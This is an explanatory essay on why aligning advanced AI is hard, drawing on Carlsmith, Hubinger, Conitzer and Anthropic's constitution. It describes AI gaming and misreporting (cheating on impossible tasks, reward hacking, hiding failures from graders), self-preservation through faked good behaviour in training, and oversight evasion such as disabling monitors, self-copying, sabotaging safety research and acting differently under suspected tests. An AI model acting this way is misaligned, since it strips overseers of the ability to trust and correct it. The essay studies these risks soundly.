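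The more opportunities an AI has to do something catastrophic, the more reliably it must refuse them. Suppose an AI refuses 99.99% of these opportunities, and that each is independent. It has a 99% chance of getting through 100 of them without a disaster, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. Limiting the AI's opportunities therefore matters as much as improving its motives.

The independence assumption becomes less plausible when the AI is searching for ways to achieve something. Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue results over years, for instance to make money without breaking the law. The law will sometimes rule out profitable actions, so a capable planner has a reason to look for others that its concept of "illegal" doesn't quite cover. It then finds the flaws in that concept far more often than it would by chance. This is again the problem of optimising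 against an imperfect judge, but the judge is now the AI's own rule.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI will probably have options that no human could have thought of, and that our concepts may fit them awkwardly at best. It would then be hard to give the AI sensible instructions, even if it would follow them. He notes that nobody can give a direct example, since a person would have to think of the option to describe it.

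### When the judge can no longer check the work

Two researchers at Anthropic think current models are easier to align than superhuman ones will be. One of them, Jan Leike, who leads its Alignment Science team, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, Transformer reports. His point matters most for superhuman work that people can't check. They can check some of it, such as a mathematical proof that they could never have found but can verify step by step.

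Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is positive about today's models. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want after ideal reflection, he says it would be close and he would probably pick Claude. People can still read a record of what these models did and see whether anything was wrong, though they may need another model's help if the record is long. His concern is that once a system does things too complex for people to follow, they will lose the correct answers that let them find and fix faults.

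In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three sources. He reviewed them nearly two years later:

| How misalignment could arise | Chance of catastrophe, estimated in 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10% | Reduced to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
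| Long-term tasks in the real world reward seeking power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

The third source fits Carlsmith's concern about AIs that pursue results over years. Hubinger's example is an AI trained to run a business. Resources and influence help a business make money, so training would reward the AI for acquiring them. An AI that develops long-term goals in this way would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals.

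Hubinger also disagreed with Garriga-Alonso about the chain of supervision, because he worried that the gap in capability between one model and the next would keep growing. Another participant answered that this depends on how you measure capability, since progress looks steady on chess-style ratings but exponential when measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems, so models weren't yet supervising their successors by themselves.

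Carlsmith's argument that some error is tolerable holds only partly when people can't check the AI's work. It covers an AI whose concept of following instructions is a little odd, but the mistakes that feedback teaches cluster where the judge is wrong. If graders have repeatedly rewarded reports that hid a failure, an AI may have learned to judge its work by whether a grader would say it followed the instructions. That test gives the right answer on every input people can check, but fails wherever they can be fooled.

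Some kinds of bad behaviour leave traces even when nobody can follow the AI's work. Logs can record an AI copying itself to another computer or switching off a monitor, and developers can penalise these actions without judging the rest of its work. Research is harder to protect. Hubinger is particularly worried about AIs that sabotage safety research, perhaps just by flipping a plus or minus sign in an experiment. Such an AI wouldn't need the power to take over itself, because if it helped design its successor, it could align that successor with its own goals and let it take over instead.

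This matters because Carlsmith's plan, like Garriga-Alonso's, depends on using AI to help with alignment research. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have solved the problem. People still have to make sure that good behaviour in safe tests carries over to the first situation where failure would be catastrophic, and strange motives make that harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. If people have to use such systems, he wants to move away from them quickly.

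### Pointing with written principles

Developers can also try to describe the goal in words, using concepts the model has already learned. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that describes the character and values the company wants the model to have and explains why. Transformer notes that written principles can't guide a model that doesn't understand notions like "helpful" and "harmless".

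In its basic form, the method has a model criticise its own draft answer against a principle and rewrite it. Developers then train the model to produce the improved version. Next, an AI judge compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices supply the reward. Anthropic says that Claude uses the 2026 constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger explains that ordinary reinforcement learning searches blindly among the kinds of behaviour a model can produce until something scores well, because the model isn't told what the reward is for. If the model has already read a detailed description of an aligned AI, the search might have a good place to start. He hopes that developers could then reward only the qualities that are easy to check, and that the model would pick up the rest of the character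 too.

An experiment at Anthropic produced this effect with a bad character. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about AIs that exploit the flaws of reward models, including a list of their behaviours. They then rewarded some of the listed behaviours, and the model showed the others as well. So a written description can determine how training generalises. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had made up the list. They wouldn't know this with an AI whose work they couldn't follow. Jose and Stastny later tried and failed to give cheating an innocent meaning, which suggests that description works less well against an association the model already has.

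Gao's objection that pointing with language "just passes the buck" applies here too, because something must still connect the word "honest" to the model's own representation of what is true. The description may make that connection well in a language model that already reasons largely in human terms, but it would work less well in the alien systems Gao was worried about.

Written principles don't remove the proxy problem, because someone or something still has to decide whether an answer complied. A model can understand "don't mislead people" perfectly and still earn more reward for a misleading answer that the judge believes. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), they found that too much training could make a model overly harsh, or lead it to put stock reassurances into most of its answers to hostile prompts. Such a model has over-optimised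 for an AI judge's preferences, as earlier models had for predictions of human preferences.

An AI judge has some advantages over a hurried human rater. It can read a whole log, run the program or compare a report with what happened, and developers can rewrite a principle that produces bad verdicts. Describing the intended concept in writing also makes it easier for training to find, so training can tolerate some bad grading, but not an unlimited amount. In the earlier example of the labelled trees, each mistaken label put the intended concept at a disadvantage of about 6.6 bits. If a written description made that concept 300 bits easier to find, 46 such mistakes would cancel the advantage.

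The measured results so far don't isolate the effect of a constitution. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible tasks 35% of the time despite a plain written instruction not to, and OpenAI's o3 did not follow similar instructions in METR's tests. Neither test compared a model trained on written principles with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Such a comparison would be most informative on tasks where the judge makes known mistakes, because complying and appearing to comply earn different rewards only on those tasks.

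### Models that suspect a test

Most of the evidence for good behaviour comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Hubinger saw signs in 2025 that models were getting better at recognising tests. A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post said this awareness was rising rapidly and had already interfered with test results.

Suppose, for example, that a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. We can then be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such situations. But if it suspected it was being tested in 96% of those tests, only 120 show what it does when it suspects nothing, and those are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%.

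A model that wonders whether it is being tested may mention the possibility and then do what it would have done anyway, as an honest employee might during an audit. But a model that behaves well only for the test would produce the same results. The suspicion therefore weakens the evidence for Garriga-Alonso's optimism, though it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

The same problem affects Carlsmith's plan, which relies on studying safe situations to predict what an AI will do in dangerous ones. A model that can tell them apart could follow instructions only in the safe ones. Hubinger's preferred remedy is to look inside the model, because a more capable model can fake good behavior better during a test but may be no better at avoiding thoughts about what it is doing. But he warns that detecting a bad motive doesn't remove it, and that training the model until the detector finds nothing may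 only teach it to evade the detector.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, draws on 25 expert interviews. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after incidents. Monitoring a model's real work avoids staged scenarios, but it can reveal a failure only after the model has had a real opportunity to cause harm.
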